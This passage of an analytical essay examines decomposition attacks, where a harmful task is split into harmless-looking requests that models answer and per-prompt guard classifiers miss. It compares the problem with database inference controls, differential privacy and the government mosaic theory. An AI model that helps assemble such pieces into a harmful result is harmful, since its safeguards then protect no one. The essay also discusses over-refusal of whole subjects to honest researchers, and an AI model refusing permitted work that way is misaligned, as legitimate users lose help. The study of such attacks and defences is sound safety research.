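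The drop in refusals also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5-mini's refusal rate fell from 88% to 6% on DecompBench, but only from 46% to 24% on MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark that takes harmful tasks from older tests and spreads them over several turns. Tasks that divide less neatly than DecompBench's will probably be refused more often than its results suggest.

As a control, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model (8 billion parameters) with its refusals removed. It refused none of them and completed none. A model with a refusal rate of zero may therefore still be harmless if it lacks the skill to do the tasks. But an attacker could choose a much stronger model, such as GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed.

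### Telling harmful pieces from harmless ones

Brown and colleagues tested whether a guard classifier, Llama Guard 3, could recognise pieces of harmful questions when it scored each prompt without context. The harmful examples came from questions that guarded models refuse, and the harmless ones came from WMDP questions, which the same models answer. The researchers ran the same test on jailbreak prompts, then repeated both tests after training the classifier on a fifth of the prompts.

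They report the area under the curve, which is the probability that the classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1.

| Prompts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Training on examples of the exact attack favours the defender, but the trained classifier did only slightly better on pieces of split tasks than the untrained one did on jailbreaks.

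A classifier with an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 would be hard to use in practice. Suppose the harmful and harmless scores both follow bell curves of equal width, and the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. The classifier would then catch about 9% of the attack pieces, compared with 28% of the jailbreaks at an area of 0.89. If 100 of every million prompts were attack pieces, it would catch about nine of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

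Training raised the score far above 0.5, so these pieces were not perfectly disguised. Some of the improvement may come from other differences between the two sets of questions, since Brown and colleagues had a model rewrite the harmful ones to be harder as well as more dangerous. The small model that wrote the pieces may also have left clues that a better model would avoid.

The test is harder than filtering ordinary traffic because its harmless examples are WMDP questions, which are much closer in subject to a piece of a weapons question. A classifier should easily separate such a piece from a request for a birthday poem. WMDP questions, however, resemble what a working biologist might ask, and biologists are among the people a strict filter would block.

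### Partial refusals

Many responses contain both a refusal and some of the requested information. An assistant asked about the finance director might decline to discuss anyone's travel plans, then mention that the finance team is in Norway this week. A test that checks for refusal language would count this response as a refusal, even though the mention of Norway rules out Dogwood, the only one of the four firms outside Oslo.

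*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* separates outright refusals, which give nothing useful, from partial refusals, which withhold something or warn the user but still give relevant information. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of 3,000 pieces outright and 19.2% partly. It ranks fifth of the eight models tested when only outright refusals count, but first when partial refusals are included, with 21% compared with 16% for DeepSeek-Chat.

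The broader count would make GPT-5.2 look like the most cautious model, yet its joined answers scored highest for usefulness. The paper warns that a refusal rate is "not a standalone safety score". However, a single language model assigned the grades, and they don't show how much the partly refused answers contributed to the final result.

Partial answers can be intentional. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety policy allows instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. During training, each answer earns a reward of

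*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* scores helpfulness and *s* scores safety, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a borderline question scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety. It earns 0.18. A safe general answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 earns 0.6, and a curt refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1 earns 0.1. The model learns to give the general answer.

OpenAI changed its training because its earlier model o3 could fully answer a neutrally worded question but refuse a more suspicious version that asked for the same information. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the new training made models safer on dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It may also weaken decomposition attacks that use borderline requests, because the model would leave out the practical details.

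But both training scores, like the refusal rate, depend only on one prompt and its answer, so they miss harm that comes from combining several answers. If a piece of a harmful task is harmless by itself, a full answer gets the highest safety score, and the most helpful version earns the largest reward.

### What refusal rates are good for

Refusal rates on whole tasks measure how well a model resists people who ask directly, which matters because many do, including several of the attackers in the misuse reports. Refusing whole tasks also forces more careful attackers to plan how to split the task, which takes skill and may fail. Five of the seven agents in DecompBench completed no whole tasks.

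Refusal rates may help to rank models. Among the six agents that refused most of the whole tasks, Claude Opus 5 refused the most and completed the fewest in pieces, while GPT-5-mini refused the fewest and completed the most. Only GLM-5.3 clearly breaks the pattern. This could be a coincidence, because there are only six models and execution errors caused most of the failures. Even if the ranking is right, a high refusal rate is a poor guide to how many tasks a model will complete in pieces. Opus 5 refused 96% of whole tasks but completed 43% of tasks in pieces.

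Refusal rates on the pieces are more informative, since the subquestion attacks succeeded less often against models that refused more pieces. Refusing more pieces therefore protects against the attack, but it also means refusing people who ask the same things innocently.

### Test questions that measure too little

Even for direct requests, a refusal rate is useful only if the test set contains tasks that guarded models refuse and that attackers can't easily get done elsewhere. Brown and colleagues found that common test sets fail one of these conditions. Even strictly trained Claude models answer almost all of WMDP. HarmBench contains openly harmful requests, but attackers can easily get them answered elsewhere. With a simple jailbreak, most of the models the team tried, including relatively weak ones, scored above 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks. A guarded model's refusal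 of such a task offers little protection, because a weak unrestricted model can do it.

Few questions are both refused by a strong model and too hard for small models. Brown and colleagues had 4,042 candidate questions on which several strong models agreed about the answer. Claude refused 1,227 of them, and only 50 biology questions and a few on cybersecurity remained after the team removed those that small models could answer. A four-option question stayed only if small models missed it in at least four of five runs, so lucky guesses explain some of the removals. But guessing alone would have removed only about 37% of the questions, far fewer than the team removed. For most of the questions Claude refused, the refusal apparently wasn't needed to keep the answer from an attacker.

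Tests of direct requests also stop distinguishing between models once nearly all of them pass. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on that model's safety report, thezvi writes that Anthropic's test had reached this point, with a score of 99.78%, and that refusals of harmless requests had become more useful to measure. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 also responds harmlessly to single harmful requests at a high rate, and that it has some of the lowest refusal rates on harmless requests of any recent model. Honest users want those low refusal rates, but they also help an attacker who has split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests.

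## How databases leak through permitted queries

Database researchers studied this kind of leak decades before it became a concern in language models. A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as how many people work in a department or what they earn in total, while its owner tries to keep each person's record confidential. A user who asks enough permitted questions can often work out a confidential record from the answers. Researchers call this the inference problem and the methods for preventing it inference controls. Surveys of the problem include Farkas and Jajodia's *The Inference Problem* (2002).

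Denning and Denning's *Data Security* distinguishes inference controls from access controls, which regulate who may read which data. Access controls don't help here because the user never reads a confidential record. *Secure Databases* (1979) points out that such mechanisms have "no notion of a history of information already given out". A guard classifier that checks one prompt at a time has the same limitation.

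### Working out one salary

Suppose a firm has 50 staff, and its personnel database gives salary totals only for groups of 5 to 45 people. One department has ten members, including one director. A user asks for the department's total and gets 520,000. The user then asks for the total for everyone in the department except directors and gets 430,000. The difference, 90,000, is the director's salary.

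The lower limit stops the user from asking about the director alone. The firm needs the upper limit too, because otherwise the user could subtract the total for the other 49 people from the total for all 50.

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, call the group of nine an individual tracker, an idea they credit to Jan Schlörer. The user describes the target by two conditions, *A* ("in the department") and *B* ("is a director"). The tracker *T* is everyone who meets *A* but not *B*. If *q* stands for the total of a group, and *C* for the target, then

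*q*(*C*) = *q*(*A*) − *q*(*T*).

This requires the user to know enough about the director to describe them uniquely, and each new target needs a new tracker. Denning and colleagues removed both restrictions with the general tracker, a single group that a user can query to expose anyone in the database. If a database has *n* records and answers questions about groups of *k* to *n* − *k* people, any group of 2*k* to *n* − 2*k* people can serve as a general tracker. In the firm, that means any group of 10 to 40 people, including the department.

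The user first adds the total for *T* to the total for everyone outside *T*, which gives the total *Q* for the whole staff. For any group *C* that is too small to ask about directly,

*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *Q*.

The two groups on the right together include everyone once and the members of *C* twice, so subtracting *Q* leaves the total for *C*. Suppose the 40 people outside the department earn 1,880,000, which makes *Q* 2,400,000. The user wants the salary of the firm's only accountant. The total for "in the department or an accountant" is 591,000, and the total for "outside the department or an accountant" is 1,880,000. Their sum is 2,471,000, and subtracting *Q* gives the accountant's salary, 71,000. The user doesn't need to know which department the accountant works in.

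### Why stricter size limits fail

The firm could narrow the range of permitted group sizes. A general tracker can exist only if *k* is at most a quarter of *n*, so at most 12 here. But Denning and colleagues show that a pair of groups, one inside the other, can do the same job until *k* passes a third of *n*. To rule out both methods, the firm would have to refuse every group smaller than 17 or larger than 33. Subtraction would still work, since a group of 20 and the same group without one person are both permitted.

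Even allowing only one group size doesn't protect individual salaries if users can choose the members freely. Suppose the database gives salary totals only for groups of five people. A user takes the director and five colleagues and asks for the six totals that each leave out one of them. Each salary appears in five of those totals, so adding them up and dividing by five gives the total for all six people. Subtracting the total that leaves out the director gives the director's salary.

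Size limits fail because the leak is in the difference between two groups. That difference can be one person however large the groups are.

Trackers are also easy to find. If a user chose a group by tossing a coin for each of the 50 staff, it would be a general tracker in all but about six cases in a million. Real users usually have to select people by recorded characteristics, such as department or age, so they have fewer groups to choose from. But Denning and colleagues prove that if *n* is at least 4*k*, a general tracker exists whenever the characteristics divide people into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes, or 11 in the firm. Databases with more detailed records, which are more useful to honest analysts, are more likely to meet this condition. In one medical database they cite, ten characteristics were enough to tell 98% of the records apart.

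### Checking each question against earlier ones

*Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlörer, 1983) compares controls by their security, the resources they require, and how much harmless information they withhold or distort. One simple control is to refuse any question about a group that overlaps too much with an earlier group. This stops trackers but makes the database useless for research, because after giving the total for all staff, the database would have to refuse the total for women.

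A more selective control, query auditing, refuses a question only if the answer would expose someone when combined with earlier answers. Denning and Schlörer describe an algorithm by Chin and Ozsoyoglu that writes each question as a row of numbers, with a 1 for every person in the group and a 0 for everyone else. The question about the department gives a row with ten 1s, and the question that leaves out the director gives a row with nine. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves a single 1 in the director's column, so the auditor refuses the second question. The algorithm checks every combination of rows that addition and subtraction can produce. Its running time grows with the square of the number of people, which is practical for a small database.

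This auditor protects only the exact values of single records. A user could still learn that a salary lies in a narrow range. A user could also learn the combined salary of two directors, and either director could then subtract their own salary to find the other's.

The order of the questions also affects what the auditor allows. Once it has given the total for the ten, it must permanently refuse the total for the nine, and vice versa. Finding the largest set of answers that is safe to release is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

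The firm must also decide whose questions to combine. If it keeps a separate record for each user, two colleagues can ask one question each and compare the answers. A shared record prevents this, but each user's questions reduce what the others may ask.

### What a refusal gives away

A refusal can itself reveal the secret. The lecture slides *Query Auditing* give an example by Kobbi Nissim, adapted here to salaries. Suppose a team of three earns 150,000 in total, and a user who knows this asks for the highest salary. If that salary is more than 50,000, the answer doesn't show who earns what, so the auditor gives it. If all three earn exactly 50,000, the answer would expose all of them, so the auditor refuses. A user who knows how the auditor works can therefore deduce all three salaries from the refusal.

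Simulatable auditing remedies this by deciding whether to answer using only information the user already has. The auditor checks every set of salaries that fits the earlier answers, and refuses if the new answer would expose someone in any of them. Three salaries that total 150,000 could all be 50,000, in which case giving the highest would reveal all three, so the auditor refuses to give it whatever the team earns. The refusal reveals nothing, but the auditor must also refuse many questions it could have answered safely. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* develops a method of this kind for mixtures of totals, maximums and other statistics.

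The company assistant from the takeover example could make the same mistake. If it says "no" when an employee asks whether the company is buying Alder, Cedar or Dogwood, but refuses to discuss Birch, the refusal reveals that Birch is the target. To keep the target secret, it has to refuse all four questions.

### The Chinese Wall rule

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised a rule from finance that also depends on a person's history. An analyst who knows one company's secrets should not advise its competitors, so the rule groups the files of competing companies into a conflict class and lets each analyst read the files of at most one company per class. A new analyst may start with any company. After opening one oil company's files, the analyst can still open a bank's files but not another oil company's. The computer system enforces this with a table of who has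 read what.

An analyst who works for an oil company and a bank could get around the rule by copying the oil company's secrets into the bank's files, where a colleague who works for a rival oil company might read them. Brewer and Nash therefore bar anyone who can read one company's confidential information from writing in another company's files.

The rule prevents an analyst from comparing two competitors' confidential files. It also requires at least as many analysts as there are companies in the largest class of competitors. Even that many may not be enough, because if five analysts each cover a different car maker and all choose the same oil company, none of them is allowed to read its rival's files.

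Brewer and Nash relax the rule for information that has been disguised so that it no longer identifies the company. They assume that such disguise is possible and explicitly set aside the problem of inference, so the rule controls which files people read but not what they can deduce from disguised ones. According to *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, Lin found a major flaw in their proof in the same year.

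The company planning the takeover could put the finance director's travel, the lawyers' speciality and the accounting rules in one conflict class. An employee who had learned about the director's trip to Oslo could not then ask about the other two. This would work if the company knew in advance which facts combine, and if the employee had only one account and no colleagues willing to ask for them. It would hinder a secretary who books the director's flights and also deals with the lawyers.

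### How much noise is enough

A database can give slightly wrong answers instead of refusing. Suppose the firm rounds every total to the nearest 10,000. Each total may then be off by up to 5,000, and the difference between two totals by up to 10,000. The user still learns that the director earns between 80,000 and 100,000.

If the database draws new random noise for each answer, a user can reduce the noise by repeating a question and averaging the answers. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10,000, the average of 100 answers has a standard error of 1,000. Giving the same answer to the same question prevents this, but users can ask the same thing in different ways. Denning and Schlörer note that a database can't efficiently recognise all equivalent questions unless its owner restricts the query language. Noise can also produce absurd answers, such as a total of 31.72 children.

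In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved how much noise a database needs if users may ask any number of questions. Their reconstruction theorem concerns a database with one secret bit for each of *n* people, such as whether that person has received a formal warning. A user can choose any group and ask how many of its members have a 1. Each answer is wrong by at most *E*.

A user with unlimited computing power can ask about every possible group and then search for a list of *n* bits that fits every answer to within *E*. The search must succeed, because the true list fits. The people whom the user's list wrongly marks with a 1 form one of these groups, and the list's count for that group exceeds the true count by the group's size. Both counts are within *E* of the same answer, so they differ by at most 2*E*, and the group has at most 2*E* members. The same argument applies to people wrongly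 marked with a 0, so the list contains at most 4*E* mistakes. In a firm of 50, if the answers are off by at most one, the user gets at least 46 people right.

If a user can ask about every possible group of people in a database, protecting it requires noise proportional to the database's size, which would make the answers worthless. This attack isn't practical, because even a database of 50 people would take about 10¹⁵ questions. But users with realistic computing power can still recover nearly every bit of a database of *n* people unless the noise is at least of the order of √*n*, as Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006) explain in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*.

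Ignoring constant factors, noise of √*n* is 1,000 for a database of a million people, which is a small error in a count of half a million. For 50 people it is about 7, which would ruin a count of ten. The owner can use less noise by limiting the number of questions. Dwork and colleagues report that noise well below √*n* can be enough if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of records.

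### Differential privacy

The same 2006 paper introduced the guarantee now known as differential privacy, under the name ε-indistinguishability. Let *x* and *x*′ be two versions of a database that differ in one person's record, and let *T*(*x*) be the full list of questions and answers that a user obtains from *x*. The guarantee is that for every such pair and every possible list *t*,

|ln(Pr[*T*(*x*) = *t*] / Pr[*T*(*x*′) = *t*])| ≤ ε.

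If ε is small, any given set of answers is almost equally likely whether the director earns 90,000 or 60,000. Seeing the answers can change the odds between any two possible salaries by a factor of at most *e*^ε, even for a user who already knows everyone else's salary.

The noise needed depends on a question's sensitivity, *S*, which is the most that altering one record can change the true answer. Dwork and colleagues add random noise from a Laplace distribution centered on zero, with an average size of *S*/ε. A headcount has a sensitivity of 1. The sensitivity of a salary total is the highest salary anyone could have. If that is 200,000 and ε is 1, the average error is 200,000. An error that large would make the total useless for a department with a wage bill of 520,000, but would hardly be noticeable for a company with a wage bill of 2.4 billion.

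The guarantee weakens as answers accumulate because the values of ε add up. The probability of a list of answers is the product of each answer's probability given the answers before it, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. The table shows the effect on a user who initially thinks two possible salaries are equally likely, if each answer has an ε of 0.1.

| Answers | Total ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest confidence in one salary |
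|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 30 | 3 | 20 times | 95% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 times | 99% |

These are upper limits, and many sets of questions reveal less. If a user asks for the headcount of every department, changing one person's record alters at most two counts, so each count needs no more noise with 100 departments than with ten.

Dwork and colleagues compare ε to a privacy budget that questions use up. An owner who wants a total ε of 1 over 50 questions can give each an ε of 0.02, but each answer then needs 50 times as much noise as the answer to a single question with an ε of 1. Otherwise the owner has to stop answering when the budget runs out. If users might share their answers, the owner has to count all their questions against one budget.

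### What carries over to language models

Glukhov and colleagues compare filters that check each answer separately to early attempts to protect privacy by deleting names from records. Those attempts failed because people could often identify someone by combining the remaining details with outside information. Such filters fail for the same reason, which supports keeping some record of what each user has already asked. Glukhov and colleagues also adapt ideas from differential privacy to limit how much a set of answers can raise an attacker's confidence in a forbidden conclusion.

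Denning and colleagues concluded that a database can't keep information about individuals completely secret while giving exact answers about arbitrary groups. A language model seems to face a similar conflict between fully answering every harmless-looking question and withholding help with harmful tasks.

But inference controls require knowing what to protect. The firm can list its 50 salaries, and users combine totals by arithmetic that an auditor can check. Similarly, the company with the takeover has only one secret and four candidate firms. A model provider can't list every dangerous conclusion, let alone every set of facts that would support one. Governments have much the same difficulty when they withhold harmless documents for fear of what they reveal together.

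Even ordinary databases leak information through dependencies between values, which arithmetic doesn't capture. *Inference Detection in Database Systems* gives the example of a job title that reveals a salary, because everyone in some junior jobs earns the same. It describes the general problem of detecting inferences as NP-complete. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* tries to prevent even partial leaks through such dependencies, but it also relies on someone marking the sensitive data first.

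Differential privacy also doesn't hide the kind of information that most misuse relies on. It hides what depends on one person's record but lets users learn general facts. If a database shows that smoking is linked to heart disease, users can better guess a particular smoker's health, and Dwork and colleagues don't count this as a breach. Someone planning a chemical attack usually wants general facts. Training a model with differential privacy could help hide a detail found in only one document, but not chemistry found in hundreds of textbooks.

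The company could instead apply the definition to the takeover itself and require every answer to be almost equally likely whichever firm it is buying. Suppose the finance director is in Oslo or Hamburg, depending on the target, and ε is 1. If the assistant is equally accurate in both cases, it can name the right city at most 73% of the time, so more than a quarter of the colleagues trying to arrange a meeting would get the wrong city.

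An attacker's prior knowledge also makes leaks harder to prevent. Dwork and Naor's *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* mentions newspapers, medical studies and labour statistics as outside sources an attacker might use. Differential privacy limits the change in the odds whatever the attacker has read. Without such a guarantee, a provider has to guess what the attacker knows, such as whether an employee has the table of four firms.

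Finally, a model answers in prose. The firm can calculate how much one salary affects a total and add noise to match, but nobody knows how to calculate how much a paragraph about laboratory equipment contributes to every harmful project it might serve. Adding errors to the paragraph could also endanger an honest reader. Recognising equivalent questions is hard in a formal query language and harder in English. An attacker can also put some of the questions to another provider, whose answers don't count towards the first provider's budget.

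An attacker needs no skill to subtract two exact totals, and the result is certain to be the director's salary. Combining a language model's prose answers is harder because it takes knowledge and judgement, and any of the answers may be wrong. A provider may therefore be able to stop many attackers even if it cannot guarantee stopping all of them.

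## The mosaic argument in government secrecy

Governments face a similar problem when they decide which documents to release. According to the mosaic argument, which lawyers usually call the mosaic theory, harmless items can together reveal a secret, so officials may have to withhold the harmless items too. Jaffer (2010) points out in *The Mosaic Theory* that nobody seriously disputes the factual claim that harmless items can be combined in this way. The takeover example shows how three dull answers can identify a firm. Disputes begin when a government uses the argument to keep a particular item secret.

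### What a yes or no can reveal

*Halkin v. Helms* (1978), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, arose from a lawsuit by 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War. They alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had collected their international messages without warrants. To pursue the case, they needed the government to say whether it had, and they argued that a bare yes or no would reveal nothing about the agency's methods.

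The court called this naive. Suppose a foreign government had written to ten of the plaintiffs, five by one telegraph route and five by another. If the NSA admitted intercepting only the messages to the first five, the foreign government would learn which route was safe. The court therefore let the government refuse to confirm or deny any interception, so the plaintiffs could not prove their claims.

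This inference is specific enough to examine, because it identifies the pieces, the secret and the step between them. But the court also compared intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous bits of information, and held that judges owe the government's secrecy claims the "utmost deference". That reasoning would cover almost any fact about the NSA.

Judge Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, objected that the judges had largely taken the government's word. A Senate committee had already published a lot about one of the two interception programmes, and in another lawsuit the government had admitted intercepting six of a man's messages. The trial judge had heard the NSA's secret testimony and still thought the government could safely answer questions about that programme. An adversary who already has most of the mosaic may learn little from one more piece.

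In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the argument to a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. The requesters wanted to know who had worked on MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on brainwashing and interrogation. The Court let the CIA withhold the researchers' names. It also let the CIA withhold the names of their institutions, because someone familiar with the research could often work out who had done it from where it took place.

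Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, complained that the CIA didn't have to claim that releasing the names would harm national security. But he too would have protected details that could lead to a source who had been promised confidentiality. The justices agreed that harmless details could expose secrets, but disagreed about which secrets deserved protection.

### The rule on compilations

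The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which set rules for classifying national security information, treated combinations more narrowly. Section 1.7(e) allowed officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that qualified for classification itself and that the individual items did not already reveal. For it to qualify, an official had to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. An earlier order had the same wording, and the Federation of American Scientists reported that the Navy had told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations.

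Suppose the company in the takeover example had such a rule. A memo listing the finance director's trip to Oslo, the lawyers' work in shipping and the switch to American accounting rules would be confidential, because together these facts point to Birch. The rule would stop someone from handing over the memo, but the employee could still get each fact by asking for it separately. Similarly, a guarded model may refuse a whole task but answer the pieces.

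The company could instead make any one of the three facts confidential, which would leave two possible firms. But the colleagues who need that fact would lose it too, and the secret would be safe only if nobody found the fact elsewhere. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, first published in 1992, argues more generally that classification always has drawbacks, so officials should reserve it for information that needs protection and that they can keep from an adversary.

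The order applied only to information that the government owned, produced or controlled, so it gave officials no general power over a private person who assembled something dangerous from public sources.

### The hydrogen bomb article

A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, restricts "all data" about the design of nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified it. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. The editors asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical details. The department replied that the article contained secrets, and the government went to court to stop publication.

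In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, the government claimed that it could classify even public information if someone collated it into a form that threatened immediate and irreparable harm. The magazine replied that its article contained only information that anyone could find with a diligent search.

Judge Warren sided with the government and temporarily barred publication of the disputed passages. But he found that the article contained some vital concepts that were not public, along with others that had appeared in scattered sources, so he didn't have to decide whether wholly public facts can become secret when combined. The case therefore supports the mosaic argument less than the government's claim suggests.

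Warren did give weight to the skill Morland needed to recognise which facts were relevant and to ask the right questions or guess correctly. His example of what a skilled person can learn from public material was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a magazine photograph.

Warren did not think the article would enable anyone to build a bomb in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many scientists. He thought it could save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid dead ends. The evidence for this claim about uplift was mixed. Warren noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, which suggested that the information was not easy to find. But the need for a large industry could also explain why so few countries had one.

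He justified the order mainly by what he called the disparity of risk. A later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly stopped the article, but wrongly allowing it could result in nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

Stopping the article didn't keep the information secret, as that reasoning assumed it would. The order restrained one person who had put the pieces together, but others could still do the same. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, other newspapers published the information, the government gave up, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979.

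### A test with open literature

The government had already tested how far someone could get with pieces of public information. In spring 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, and were new to weapons work, to design a nuclear weapon. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left the next year. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might acquire the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified records, describes the experiment's rules.

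The physicists could use only open literature and unclassified computing and technical help. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that facial expressions wouldn't reveal whether they were on the right track. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three. The official conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible nuclear weapon.

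The result supports the mosaic argument's factual claim, since public pieces were enough for a design. It also weakens the case for withholding more of them, because the physicists succeeded with what was already available. But it is weaker evidence of what an ordinary attacker could do. The laboratory selected its physicists strictly, ranked these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates, and doubted that just any three physicists would have managed it. The experiment also can't show how much secrecy slowed them down, because it had no comparison group with access to the classified documents as well as the public ones.

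When the Department of Energy later released the physicists' report, its reviewers removed the list of public works the physicists had used. Anyone may read those works, but a reader with the list would know which ones matter. The Supreme Court gave a similar example in *Sims*. If the CIA subscribed to an obscure Eastern European technical journal that anyone could buy, the subscription itself might be worth hiding.

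Likewise, in a decomposition attack, a model that plans the questions may contribute more than one that answers a few of them. A provider could train its model to refuse such planning, but in the subquestion experiments, small open-weight models did the planning without the provider's model.

### Why the argument is hard to refute

According to Just Security, a site on national security law, the US government used the mosaic argument more often to resist requests for information after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pozen (2005) gave the first detailed account of this use in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*. In the abstract, reproduced in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, Pozen accepts the theory as "essentially valid" but argues that agencies have applied it in ways that nobody can falsify and that invite abuse.

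A mosaic argument is hard for a requester to rebut. Suppose an agency says that item X would reveal a secret to an adversary who already has items Y and Z. The requester would need to show that no adversary has both Y and Z, or that the three items together don't reveal the secret. But the requester doesn't know the secret and may not know what Y and Z are. The agency may decline to explain, and the Supreme Court accepted in *Sims* that an explanation could itself help a foreign intelligence service. Releasing X and waiting wouldn't settle the matter, because if no harm followed, the reason might only be that the adversary was still missing Z.

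The mosaic argument is so hard to refute that it can justify withholding almost anything. The company could use it to keep its canteen menu secret, since extra fish dishes might hint at visitors from Oslo. In *Sum of Its Parts*, a 2005 WNYC Studios radio interview, Pozen called the reasoning limitless and warned that agencies may use it when they have no better grounds for secrecy. The worst example Pozen knew was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government used the argument to close a whole class of deportation hearings instead of considering the risk in each one.

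Defenders of the government's position reply that an outsider can't know what an adversary already holds. The agency knows the secret and much of what it has released, and it employs people who do this kind of analysis, so its judgement should be taken seriously. But the agency may not know what the adversary holds either, and it can have other motives for secrecy, such as avoiding embarrassment, which the 2009 order expressly forbade as a reason to classify. Pozen thought courts should defer to agencies without giving up their own review.

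*Gerstein v. Department of Justice* is an example of such a review. A reporter asked for statistics on search warrants that the FBI carries out without immediately telling the target. The government said that adversaries could use the pattern to avoid such searches. The court examined the claim, found it too weak, and ordered the release. In 2005, Pozen knew of no other Freedom of Information Act case in which the mosaic argument had failed. But the government also won most other national security cases, so its record with the mosaic argument doesn't show that judges found it especially persuasive.

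Some mosaic claims could be tested directly. An agency could give analysts the public items, with and without the disputed one, and compare how many find the secret. The FBI seems to have tried such a test. According to a 2019 opinion by the appeals judge Williams, the bureau's director described a test called "Operation Mosaic" in 1982. When someone later requested the FBI's records on the theory, the bureau won in a lower court. The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling in *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019) because the bureau had not adequately explained how it decided which files to treat as relevant.

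### From documents to requests

A court reviewing a secrecy claim has a defined set of facts and usually weeks or years to consider them. It can question officials in private and hear experts on both sides, or largely defer to the agency. A model provider has no agency to defer to and must decide on each request at once, without anyone arguing the user's case.

The agency also knows which secret it is protecting, while a model provider usually has no specific secret to work from. The CIA knew the researchers' names, so it could judge which institutions would reveal them if disclosed.

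The worry about limitless withholding is therefore stronger here, because almost any fact about chemistry or software could be a piece of something harmful. Suppose a disaster would be a million times as bad as refusing one honest question. A provider that reasoned from the disparity of risk would refuse every question whose answer had more than about a one-in-a-million chance of causing the disaster. Nobody can estimate chances that small for a single question, so a cautious provider could end up refusing whole subjects, even to the researchers who work on them.

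The calculation should count only disasters that the refusal would prevent. If nine in ten attackers could get the same answer from a textbook or another model, refusing would prevent at most a tenth of the harm but would inconvenience every honest user. A decision-maker can easily overlook this, as the *Progressive* case shows.

Under the 2009 order, by contrast, officials were not to classify information if they had significant doubt about the need to. A provider could similarly refuse a harmless-looking piece only if it could describe the harmful result and what the piece would add to it. Under that rule, the company could justify hiding the finance director's trip but not the canteen menu. The rule would not stop attacks the provider hadn't foreseen, and the company would still turn away colleagues who want to arrange a meeting with the director.

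A provider has an advantage over an agency that releases documents to the public, because it answers one user at a time and can keep a record of that user's earlier questions. It therefore doesn't have to treat every user as the best-informed adversary. But in using that record it would be assembling a mosaic itself, and could mistake a busy secretary for the employee who is trying to identify Birch. Pallitto's *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation* describes how the US government has used mosaics against people as well as to protect documents, relying on them to defeat detainees' legal challenges to their imprisonment.

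## Measuring leaked knowledge instead of forbidden outputs

The answers about Oslo, shipping and accounting rules never mention Birch, so the company assistant would pass a test for forbidden outputs. Glukhov and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring what the employee comes to believe instead. They define a score for leaked knowledge, a limit on that score for providers, and a defence that would meet the limit. The score works well in experiments where the researchers already know the right answer. The limit is much harder to use, and the theorem meant to make it practical fails on the takeover example.

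### Two kinds of attacker

Glukhov and colleagues call a jailbreaker a security adversary, meaning an attacker who wants a forbidden output. Each prompt has a set of outputs that the model must not produce, and the attacker scores 1 for getting one of them and 0 otherwise. The model is secure if the attacker always scores 0. Anyone can check the result by reading the output.

The employee is an "inferential adversary", an attacker who starts with a question and some degree of belief in each possible answer, and tries to become more confident in a forbidden one. The score can be large or small and depends on all the replies together, so even a hint counts.

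A recent privacy test shows how much the two measures can differ. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had assistants with access to a user's records write routine messages, for example to a hotel. A second model read only the incoming request and the message, then guessed at the user's health, religion or finances. When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol never named the sensitive fact, but the second model's top three guesses included it in 25.2% of cases, after subtracting how often the guesses were right for users with no such fact in their records. For example, most people could infer diabetes from a message that asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. Each case covers five versions of the message and counts as a leak if any of them reveals the fact, so the rate for a single message is probably lower.

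### The leakage score

Let *p*₀ be the attacker's belief in the forbidden answer before the attack and *p*₁ the belief afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

*p*₁ ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀),

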